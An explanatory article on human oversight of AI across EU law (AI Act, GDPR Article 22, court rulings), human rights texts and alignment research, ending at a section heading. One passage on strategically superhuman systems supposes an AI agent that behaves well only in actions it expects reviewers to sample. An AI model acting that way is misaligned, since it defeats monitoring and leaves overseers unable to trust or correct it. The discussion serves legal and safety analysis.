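# Human oversight of AI in law, human rights and alignment research

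## What human oversight means in three fields

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who can act on what they find. Legislators, especially in the European Union, have written it into statutes, and human rights bodies have put it into treaties and declarations. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, treat it as a technical problem. The three groups mean different things by the term, so an arrangement that satisfies one can fail to address another's concern.

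Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to assess claims for a disability benefit. The system rates a claim as ineligible, and the agency refuses the benefit. A lawyer applying the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, would ask whether the agency's staff could understand the system and override it. A lawyer applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, would ask whether a person took any real part in the decision. A human rights lawyer would ask how the claimant can challenge the refusal and who is accountable if it was wrong. An alignment researcher would ask whether anyone at the agency could tell if the system's assessment of the claim was sound.

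Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the agency is a deployer, meaning a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The firm that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider. An agency that builds its own system and puts it into service under its own name is both. The system counts as a high-risk AI system, one in a use or product that the Act subjects to its strictest design requirements. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, this is true even if the system only recommends an outcome to a case handler. A tool that only summarises medical reports, which the handler must then review, is not subject to the strict rules. Those rules do not bind the agency yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start to apply to this class of system on 2 December 2027,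 and an agency whose system is already running by then has until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly.

### Five questions

An overseer is whoever checks an AI system and can act on the result. This may be a case handler, an institution such as a court, or a person assisted by other AI systems. Writers on EU law usually mean something narrower. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers this stage the most important because an operator can still step in before an output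 takes effect. A tribunal that hears a claimant's appeal falls outside that focus, though a human rights lawyer may consider it the overseer that matters most.

Five questions bring out the differences: who oversees, what they oversee, when, with what power, and what counts as success.

| | AI Act | GDPR | Human rights texts | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Staff to whom the deployer gives the task | A person who takes part in the decision | Complaint bodies, courts and independent authorities, often at the claimant's request | Human evaluators, often with AI assistance |
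| What do they oversee? | The system in operation | One decision about one person | The decision, and the conduct of those responsible for it | The system's answers and actions, and the behaviour that training produces |
| When? | While the system is in use | Before the decision issues, or afterwards at the person's request | Mostly after the decision | In training, in testing and in use |
| With what power? | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | To decide differently | To overturn, provide a remedy and assign responsibility | To correct, retrain or withhold the system |
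| What counts as success? | Less risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | A decision that a machine did not make alone | An effective remedy and someone who answers for the harm | A reliable judgement of work that the evaluator could not assess unaided |

The human rights column draws on texts such as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. It requires states to give affected people enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. A claimant's ability to challenge a decision therefore does not depend on whether a case handler signed the letter, whereas under the GDPR the handler's part in the decision can matter a great deal.

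The fields disagree most about what counts as successful oversight. For Sterz and colleagues, the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and an overseer can do that only if four conditions are met. In the benefit case, the handler must be able to change the refusal (causal power), know enough about the claim and the system to see that something is wrong (epistemic access), be able to stay attentive and carry out a decision (self-control), and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). A stop button supplies only causal power. Boredom can undermine self-control, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of someone whose mind inevitably wanders while watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles because so little happens.

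Alignment researchers focus on the condition of epistemic access. Good design can help with it. The EDPS would have an eligibility system alert a human operator when, for instance, a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, but it also warns that systems often cannot assess the limits of their own capabilities. Alignment research studies the harder case, in which the handler has the authority, time and good will but still cannot tell whether an assessment is sound. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisor.

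### Gates and switches

The phrase "human in the loop" appears in all these debates but does little to resolve them, partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes an origin in aviation, where the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm, from one in autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes consequential actions. Another origin is machine learning, where people's interactions with a system are used to train it. Computer scientists therefore use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

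In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these arrangements by the human's causal role. The test is what would happen if the human did nothing. If no decision could be made without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

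The benefits agency could oversee its refusal letters in two ways. It could require a case handler to approve each letter before it goes out, or it could send the letters automatically at midnight unless a handler watching the queue pulls them first. The handler may see the same screen and spend the same thirty seconds on a file in both cases. But if the handler stays home, no letters go out under the first arrangement, while all of them go out under the second. An influential scale of automation levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, places these arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two levels.

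On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become mechanical. A handler who watches the midnight queue and lets a letter pass makes no causal difference to that letter. Watching is still useful because the handler would have stopped a bad letter, and Baum and Laux regard this kind of vigilance as much of effective oversight.

Correction is synchronous when the overseer can act before the output takes effect, as with the handler at the midnight queue. The length of the delay doesn't matter, so correction would still be synchronous if the agency held all refusals for a weekly review before releasing them. Correction is asynchronous when someone reviews decisions that have already taken effect and changes how the system behaves in future. For example, an auditor might find from the monthly logs that the system rejects too many people whose conditions fluctuate, and have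 the provider retrain it, but the retraining would not help people the agency had already refused.

Anticipatory correction means setting limits before the system acts. The agency might bar the system from refusing any claim in which two medical reports disagree. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still adjust in advance how sensitive the brake is or at what distance it engages. They count this as correction rather than ordinary design only if the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting and people can inspect the results and revise the limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a broader label, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This oversight can cover many cases, but reviewers discover harm to an individual late.

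Whether a person is a gate or a switch also depends on what counts as the decision. The same driver may have to confirm each lane change (a gate) while the car picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). A handler who signs the refusal letter is a gate for the letter but may have had no part in the score that led to it. This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

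Baum and Laux apply the distinction to the two EU laws. They read Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits decisions "based solely on automated processing", as most naturally requiring a human in the loop. They read Article 14 of the AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, as requiring a human on the loop who is prepared and in a position to intervene. They conclude that well-run oversight by a human on the loop may protect people better than the case-by-case approval that Article 22 seems to require. A handler who approves three hundred refusals a day without reading them is in the loop but oversees nothing. The EDPS, which disclaims any legal interpretation, makes the compatible practical point that deployers should treat a system as though it were operating on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

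Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, in light of *SCHUFA*, an agency could meet the Act's oversight requirements and still make an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

The distinction is more useful for describing arrangements than for interpreting the statutes. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* itself includes an approval step. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control. The article also covers systems that only advise human decision-makers, and there the overseer will often be the same handler who signs. Baum and Laux accept that one person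 can hold both roles, but they see a design problem, since someone who has to keep a process moving is part of it and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent overseer higher up to review patterns across many cases.

Some kinds of oversight don't fit the scheme well. Baum and Laux deal with systems in operation, but much of what alignment researchers call oversight happens while a model is still in training. A tribunal that restores the claimant's benefit a year later is also hard to classify, because it reverses one past decision, whereas asynchronous correction is aimed at future ones.

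People in the same causal position can form their judgements in different ways. Baum and Laux distinguish an overseer who could in principle have reached the same view independently from one whose view depends on how the system represents the case. They describe an intensive-care clinician who can override an early-warning system but has learned over time, from that system's predictions, what a patient in danger looks like. A benefits handler who has learned from years of scores what a weak claim looks like is in a similar situation. The same may apply to anyone who can evaluate an AI system only with the help of another AI system.

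### Four senses of "superhuman"

A superhuman system outperforms the best humans at the task a person must oversee. It may surpass them in speed, volume, expertise or strategy, and the overseer's options differ in each case.

Some AI systems act faster than a person can follow. A person cannot correct an emergency brake while it is acting, but many other decisions do not need to be made that fast. Nobody needs an answer on a disability benefit within a second, so a legislature could impose a waiting period, which would let a handler examine the claim as before.

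Staffing limits how many decisions people can check. If the system decides 10,000 claims a day and a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking them all would take about 440 people working seven and a half hours each. Nine people could check a random sample of 200, and if the true error rate were 5 per cent, their estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of it. That is precise enough to show whether the system is getting worse, but it doesn't help a claimant outside the sample whom the agency has wrongly refused. Sampling therefore partly serves the aims of the AI Act but does little for an individual's right to a remedy.

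Extra time and staff do not help when reviewers lack the expertise to check the system's decision. Suppose the system refuses the claim because it detects signs in scans and blood tests, which no doctor can see, that the condition will clear up within months. A reviewer who disagrees cannot know whether they have caught an error or missed something the system got right. They must either defer to the system or overrule one that is usually right. The agency can sometimes find out later by checking who recovered, but by then some claimants will have gone months without money they were owed.

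A system that is superhuman in strategy plans better than its overseers, and its plans may take the overseers into account. A program that scores benefit claims doesn't plan around its overseers, but an AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps might. If it could tell which of its actions reviewers would sample, it could behave well in those and differently elsewhere, so the sample would no longer be evidence about its other actions. A stop button would help only if someone saw a reason to press it in time.

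Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain viable for AI agents whose speed, opacity and scale prevent correction after the fact. That seems right for speed and volume, but it is much less clear for expertise and strategy. Anticipatory correction, as they define it, relies on someone inspecting what the system did and revising the limits accordingly, and the overseer of an expert or strategic system may be unable to inspect it reliably.

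## The AI Act's duty to build systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a single design duty for the provider of any high-risk system, and Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. The Act does not distinguish between systems that exceed their overseers in speed and those that exceed them in knowledge. Most AI products fall outside both articles. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

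Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill jobs in its stores. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The tool is high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires the firm to design the tool, with a suitable interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A screen that showed only a score, with no way to open the job application behind it, would probably fail this requirement even if the chain's recruiters were good at their jobs.

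The most demanding word in the article is "effectively", which Laux and Ruschemeier treat as the standard for legal assessment, so a provider that never checks whether its oversight measures work has not complied. But the word "can" limits the duty to making effective oversight possible. The firm could satisfy paragraph 1 with a well-designed screen even if a tired recruiter at the chain clicks through it without reading.

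Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For the hiring tool, the main risk is discrimination. A recruiter could foreseeably misuse it by never opening an application outside the top twenty, even though the instructions describe the ranking as a reading aid. Oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

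Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of oversight measure, and the provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before selling it, when this is technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. The software firm might display each full application next to its score, and tell the chain to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. On the wording alone, a firm could build in very little and give its customer a list of instructions.

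The main check on this is that the measures must be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger oversight than one that sorts a list that a recruiter reads in full. But the Act has no scale for comparing the two, and the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance before the sale. The provider is therefore the first to judge what is commensurate, and a regulator may not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

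Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do. For the chain's recruiters they would look roughly like this:

- (a) Understand the tool's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter should know that the training data included few people returning from long leave, and should be able to notice if the tool suddenly rejects everyone from one town.
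- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 might measure how closely an application matches the job advertisement, which is different from a 72 per cent chance that the applicant would do the job well.
- (d) Decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

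This list only partly covers Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Points (d) and (e) provide causal power, (a) and (c) provide much of the epistemic access, and (b) touches on self-control. The list does not address the fourth condition, that the overseer wants to prevent the harm.

Paragraph 4 also leaves a gap in epistemic access, because it does not expressly require that overseers be able to judge whether a particular output is right. A recruiter may know the tool's limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its scores correctly, yet still be unable to tell whether an applicant deserved to be ranked fortieth. This may not matter much for job applications, since the recruiter can read the file and form a view, but the overseer of a system with superhuman expertise cannot fall back on their own judgment in this way.

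The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a stop button is of little use for a tool that ranks a batch of applications in two seconds, whereas the power to reverse a ranking afterwards matters a great deal. But the phrase also gives a provider room to argue that an expensive safeguard is disproportionate, and lawyers from different fields would weigh that argument differently. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act merges product safety law with fundamental rights law. Product safety law measures a product against a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental rights law uses proportionality to give the individual the greatest possible protection. An error rate that is tolerable under product safety law may be hard to justify under fundamental rights law to an applicant whom the tool wrongly screened out.

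Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds some detail but is not binding. It describes built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, and mechanisms that help an overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. For example, the hiring tool could flag applications whose scores depend on very little information. Following the recital would require more of a designer than supplying a button, though it also qualifies these measures with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate".

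### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 requires two people to separately verify any match made by remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If a stadium's cameras identified a visitor as a banned supporter, one guard could not turn the visitor away based on the match alone.

How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means. Under Recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatically logging each verification could be enough. Two guards who look at the same photographs under the same "98 per cent match" banner may well make the same mistake. The rule would protect people better if the second guard could not see the score or the first guard's answer, but paragraph 5 does not require this.

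The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but applies only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators can still remove the check in these fields, where a false match may cause someone to lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use an AI system to search recorded footage still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. They also need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority for a targeted search for a suspect, in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

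### What the deployer must do

Once the supermarket chain starts using its hiring tool, Article 26 also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is the easiest of these to check. If a junior recruiter needs a manager's permission to reinstate a rejected applicant, the recruiter lacks that authority, even though the software firm has built a "reinstate" button.

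The requirement for support is much vaguer. The European Commission's text leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It sets no limit on the number of applications per recruiter and no minimum time for each. A recruiter who handles 400 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours has just over a minute for each, and the article does not specify whether that counts as adequate support.

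The provider's instructions could fill this gap, because the chain must follow them when it uses the tool. If the firm specifies that a recruiter must read every application in the bottom half of the ranking, the chain has to find the staff to do it. But the firm has a commercial reason not to specify this, since a tool that needs many recruiters is harder to sell.

While using the tool, the chain must monitor it and make sure that any input data the chain controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If the tool will also be used on employees, for example when they apply for promotion, the chain must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline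 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI.

If the chain has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to use a system's stop button.

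Deciding whether there is such a risk can be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which the provider sets its own fairness threshold, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate of 30 per cent is 75 per cent of the men's rate of 40 per cent, so the tool fails the provider's test.

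The recruiter may still conclude that the selection was fair. With groups this small, one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold also doesn't bind the recruiter, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. The provider, the deployer and a court could each judge the same seven interviews differently.

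### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier find Article 14(4)(b) odd. It requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to reduce that bias. A recruiter who knows about the bias and still accepts every ranking fits the wording.

To their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. It leaves out algorithm aversion, for instance, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The drafting history hardly explains the choice. The reference was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion discussed the problem more fully, referring to experiments and warning that a human in the loop cannot always act as a corrective, but Recital 73 does not include that explanation.

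Laux and Ruschemeier suggest one possible rationale. Lawmakers may mind less when a person wrongly rejects a machine's advice than when a person wrongly follows it, since wrongly rejecting it at least leaves the decision with a human. But a cautious provider could respond by designing its tool to cast doubt on its own results, which could lead recruiters to overrule it too often. The chain would then make worse hires, and some applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly would lose their interviews.

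The duty also falls on the software firm, which has less control over the problem than the supermarket chain. Psychological research traces automation bias partly to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The chain controls most of these, while the firm controls the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the chain must also enable awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, and it makes practical sense, but a deployer facing a fine would surely object that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

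It is also unclear how much the provider has to do. The simplest option is to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would fall short, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make it effective. The counter-argument is that lawmakers wrote a specific and weaker duty for this one bias, and courts should not use a general word elsewhere in the article to strengthen it. On this view, if awareness does not reduce errors, the fault lies with the legislation. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

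Efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts suggest ways to reduce automation bias. Designers can add reminders to the screen, slow down decisions, or record them so that patterns become visible. Slowing recruiters down might reduce their automation bias without making them more aware of it. That would serve the purpose of Article 14 better than a warning does, but it would fit the wording of paragraph 4(b) less well.

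Enforcement would be hard on either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single accepted ranking doesn't prove bias, since the recruiter may have agreed with it. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-running a company's hiring process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing two hundred approvals at three-second intervals would be good evidence. But the chain may have to keep its logs for only six months, so they could be gone by the time an applicant sues.

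A provider can treat a tool in a listed field as exempt from Article 14 if it concludes under Article 6(3) that the tool poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give even a supporting tool undue influence, and that no authority reviews the provider's conclusion before the tool goes on sale. The exemption is not open to systems that profile people, such as tools that rank job applicants, so fewer hiring tools qualify.

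### When the duties start

The software firm and the supermarket chain, like the benefits agency, do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. In the preamble, the European Union explained the change mainly by delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies needed to run the system, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

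The delay will last longer for products already on sale. According to Cooley, a law firm, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. If the software firm launches its ranking tool in November 2027, Article 14 may not apply to it for years. How regulators define a significant change will matter a lot for software updated every few weeks.

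The amendment also stopped most of the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding health and safety requirements into the separate law on machines. The amendment replaced companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to take measures to support that understanding, but it kept Article 26's specific requirement for trained overseers.

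### The draft standard and the guidelines

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that providers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Standards matter more than usual for Article 14 because they could define what "effectively" and "proportionate" mean for an actual product.

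In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By then, only the standard on how providers manage quality had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes working documents from January 2026 in which prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is now about logging. The German standards body, DIN, published the English text of prEN 18229-3 in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public enquiry on it closed on 7 October 2026.

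The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In Baum and Laux's terms, the first is mostly asynchronous correction, while the other two can allow an overseer to act before an output takes effect. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers and systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One clause sets limits on residual risk where the provider leaves measures to the deployer, which could make it harder for providers to build in very few measures and rely on instructions instead. For biometric identification, DIN lists mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other, whereas paragraph 5 contains only the word "separately" on this point.

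The draft also separates "Awareness of automation bias" from "Testing for automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with it. They thought testing every oversight arrangement for the bias might be the gold standard, but expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it. A testing requirement in the final version would go beyond a literal reading of paragraph 4(b). It would probably do less about workload, since DIN describes the document as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

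CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry has a positive outcome, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-3, providers could be relying on the first edition while the drafters are still working through objections to it.

The Commission's own guidance is at an earlier stage. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) will not be binding, since only the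 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission intends to issue further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Any official view of what "as appropriate and proportionate" requires of a hiring tool would belong in those further guidelines.

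## The GDPR's limit on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR has bound companies and public bodies since May 2018, whereas the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to start. Article 22 applies to any solely automated decision that seriously affects a person, whatever the technology, so it can cover a scoring formula from the 1990s as well as a neural network.

Paragraph 1 of Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions, and paragraph 3 sets out safeguards for people whose cases fall under two of them.

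Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software gets her score of 580 from a credit agency, compares it with the bank's cut-off of 600 and sends her a refusal within a minute, without any employee seeing the application.

### The refused loan

Article 22 applies only to decisions. The bank's refusal is plainly a decision. The agency's score of 580 may be one too, because the GDPR does not define the word and the EU's Court of Justice reads it broadly.

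The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. The refusal meets this condition because it went out before anyone at the bank had looked at the application. If an employee had looked at it first, whether the condition was met would depend on what the employee did.

The limit applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The loan refusal has no legal effect in the strict sense, since the woman had no legal right to a loan. Refusing a disability benefit does have a legal effect, because the law entitles eligible people to it. But recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The effect of a film recommendation would normally be far too minor to qualify.

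The bank therefore needs one of the three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The automated decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The bank would argue that it receives thousands of applications a day and customers expect a quick answer. The woman could reply that an employee could have looked at applications just below the cut-off.
- **Law.** EU or national law must authorise the decision and lay down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency is more likely than a bank to rely on this exception.
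- **Explicit consent.** The woman must have agreed specifically and freely. A ticked box is weak evidence of free consent if the bank offers no other way to apply.

The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as payments that reveal an illness. The bank would then need suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

If no exception applies, the bank may not decide this way, and offering to review the case afterwards does not make the refusal lawful. If the bank can rely on contract or consent, it must still let the woman obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. She might explain that a missed payment on her file belongs to someone with the same name, and an employee would have to reconsider the refusal with that in mind. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide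 the safeguards.

The legal effect of human involvement thus depends on when it happens. Article 22 does not apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision before the refusal, while having an employee reconsider the refusal afterwards is a safeguard that the article requires.

### Real and token involvement

The main guidance on what counts as a real human role in a decision comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), known as WP251, the group warned that companies cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and the person responsible must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The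 Board endorsed the guidelines when it replaced the Working Party in May 2018.

If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the law therefore still treats the decisions as made solely by machine. The same is true if the employee may overrule the software but sees only the number 580, because a single number gives them nothing to reconsider. An employee takes a real part in the decision if they read the woman's payslips, notice that she has just started a better-paid job and could approve the loan on that basis, even if they end up refusing it.

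The facts can be hard to establish in cases that fall between these. If an employee has changed none of the last 4,000 refusals, they may be approving them blindly, or the software may be good at spotting people who would not repay. WP251 says companies should record, in their data protection impact assessment, how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A regulator can then compare this record with the time stamps and with what employees say about their work.

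The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made such a judgement about Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but it did not persuade the court that their role had been much more than symbolic.

WP251 applies a similar standard to human review after the decision. The reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the result, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. An employee who only re-runs the software and reports the same score does not meet this standard.

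### When the score is the decision

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, the credit agency and the lender were separate companies. The lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

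If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. SCHUFA knew, but it said it had made no decision, and the lender that had made the decision did not have that information.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It held that an agency makes an automated individual decision when it automatically calculates a person's probability of repaying and a third party "draws strongly" on that value to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

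An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs its own exception under paragraph 2. Consent is hard to obtain because people rarely deal with the agency directly. The contract exception might cover a loan agreement with the bank, since the text refers to a contract with "a data controller", not with the body that makes the automated decision. The agency would still have to show that the decision was necessary for that agreement. SCHUFA could also try to rely on a provision of German data protection law on scoring, but the referring court doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the referring court.

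The ruling also makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The score is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below 600, but it may not be if another bank treats it as one factor among many. The agency does not control the banks' procedures and may not know them. The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on the score, and many lending practices fall between following it in "almost all cases" and treating it as one factor among many.

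If a bank employee nearly always follows a credit agency's score, the agency has made the automated decision before the employee sees the file.

### The explanation the person can demand

People cannot easily contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

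A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the assessment. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the enforcement authority decided that the company had already done enough. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what an explanation of such an assessment must contain.

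The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank's customer might learn that without one missed payment in March her score would have been 615, above the cut-off, and could then check whether she really missed that payment.

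A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

This kind of explanation works well for finding a factual error, but much less well for judging whether the system's rule is sound. The customer may learn that changing address three times lowered her score by 40 points without learning whether people who move often are worse at repaying. An employee who reviews her case may not know this either.

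### A prohibition or a right

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 50,000 applicants in a year and 200 of them object. The bank has to deal with only those 200 cases if Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, but it needs an exception for all 50,000 if Article 22 is a prohibition.

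The wording favours the narrower reading. Paragraph 1 refers to a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals. The parallel EU directive on data protection in policing expressly requires member states to prohibit decisions made solely by machine unless a law authorises them, which suggests that the legislators would have written an explicit prohibition into the GDPR if they had wanted one.

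But the exceptions make little sense if people can avoid an automated decision only by asking for a human. Someone who has given explicit consent is unlikely to object, so the consent exception would have almost no effect. The contract exception would remove the right to ask for a human, and the safeguards in paragraph 3 would then restore a very similar right.

WP251 had already treated Article 22 as a general prohibition. In *SCHUFA* the Court agreed, describing it as a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if the person concerned never invokes it. This matters most for people who do not know that a machine decided their case.

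### The Commission's rewrite

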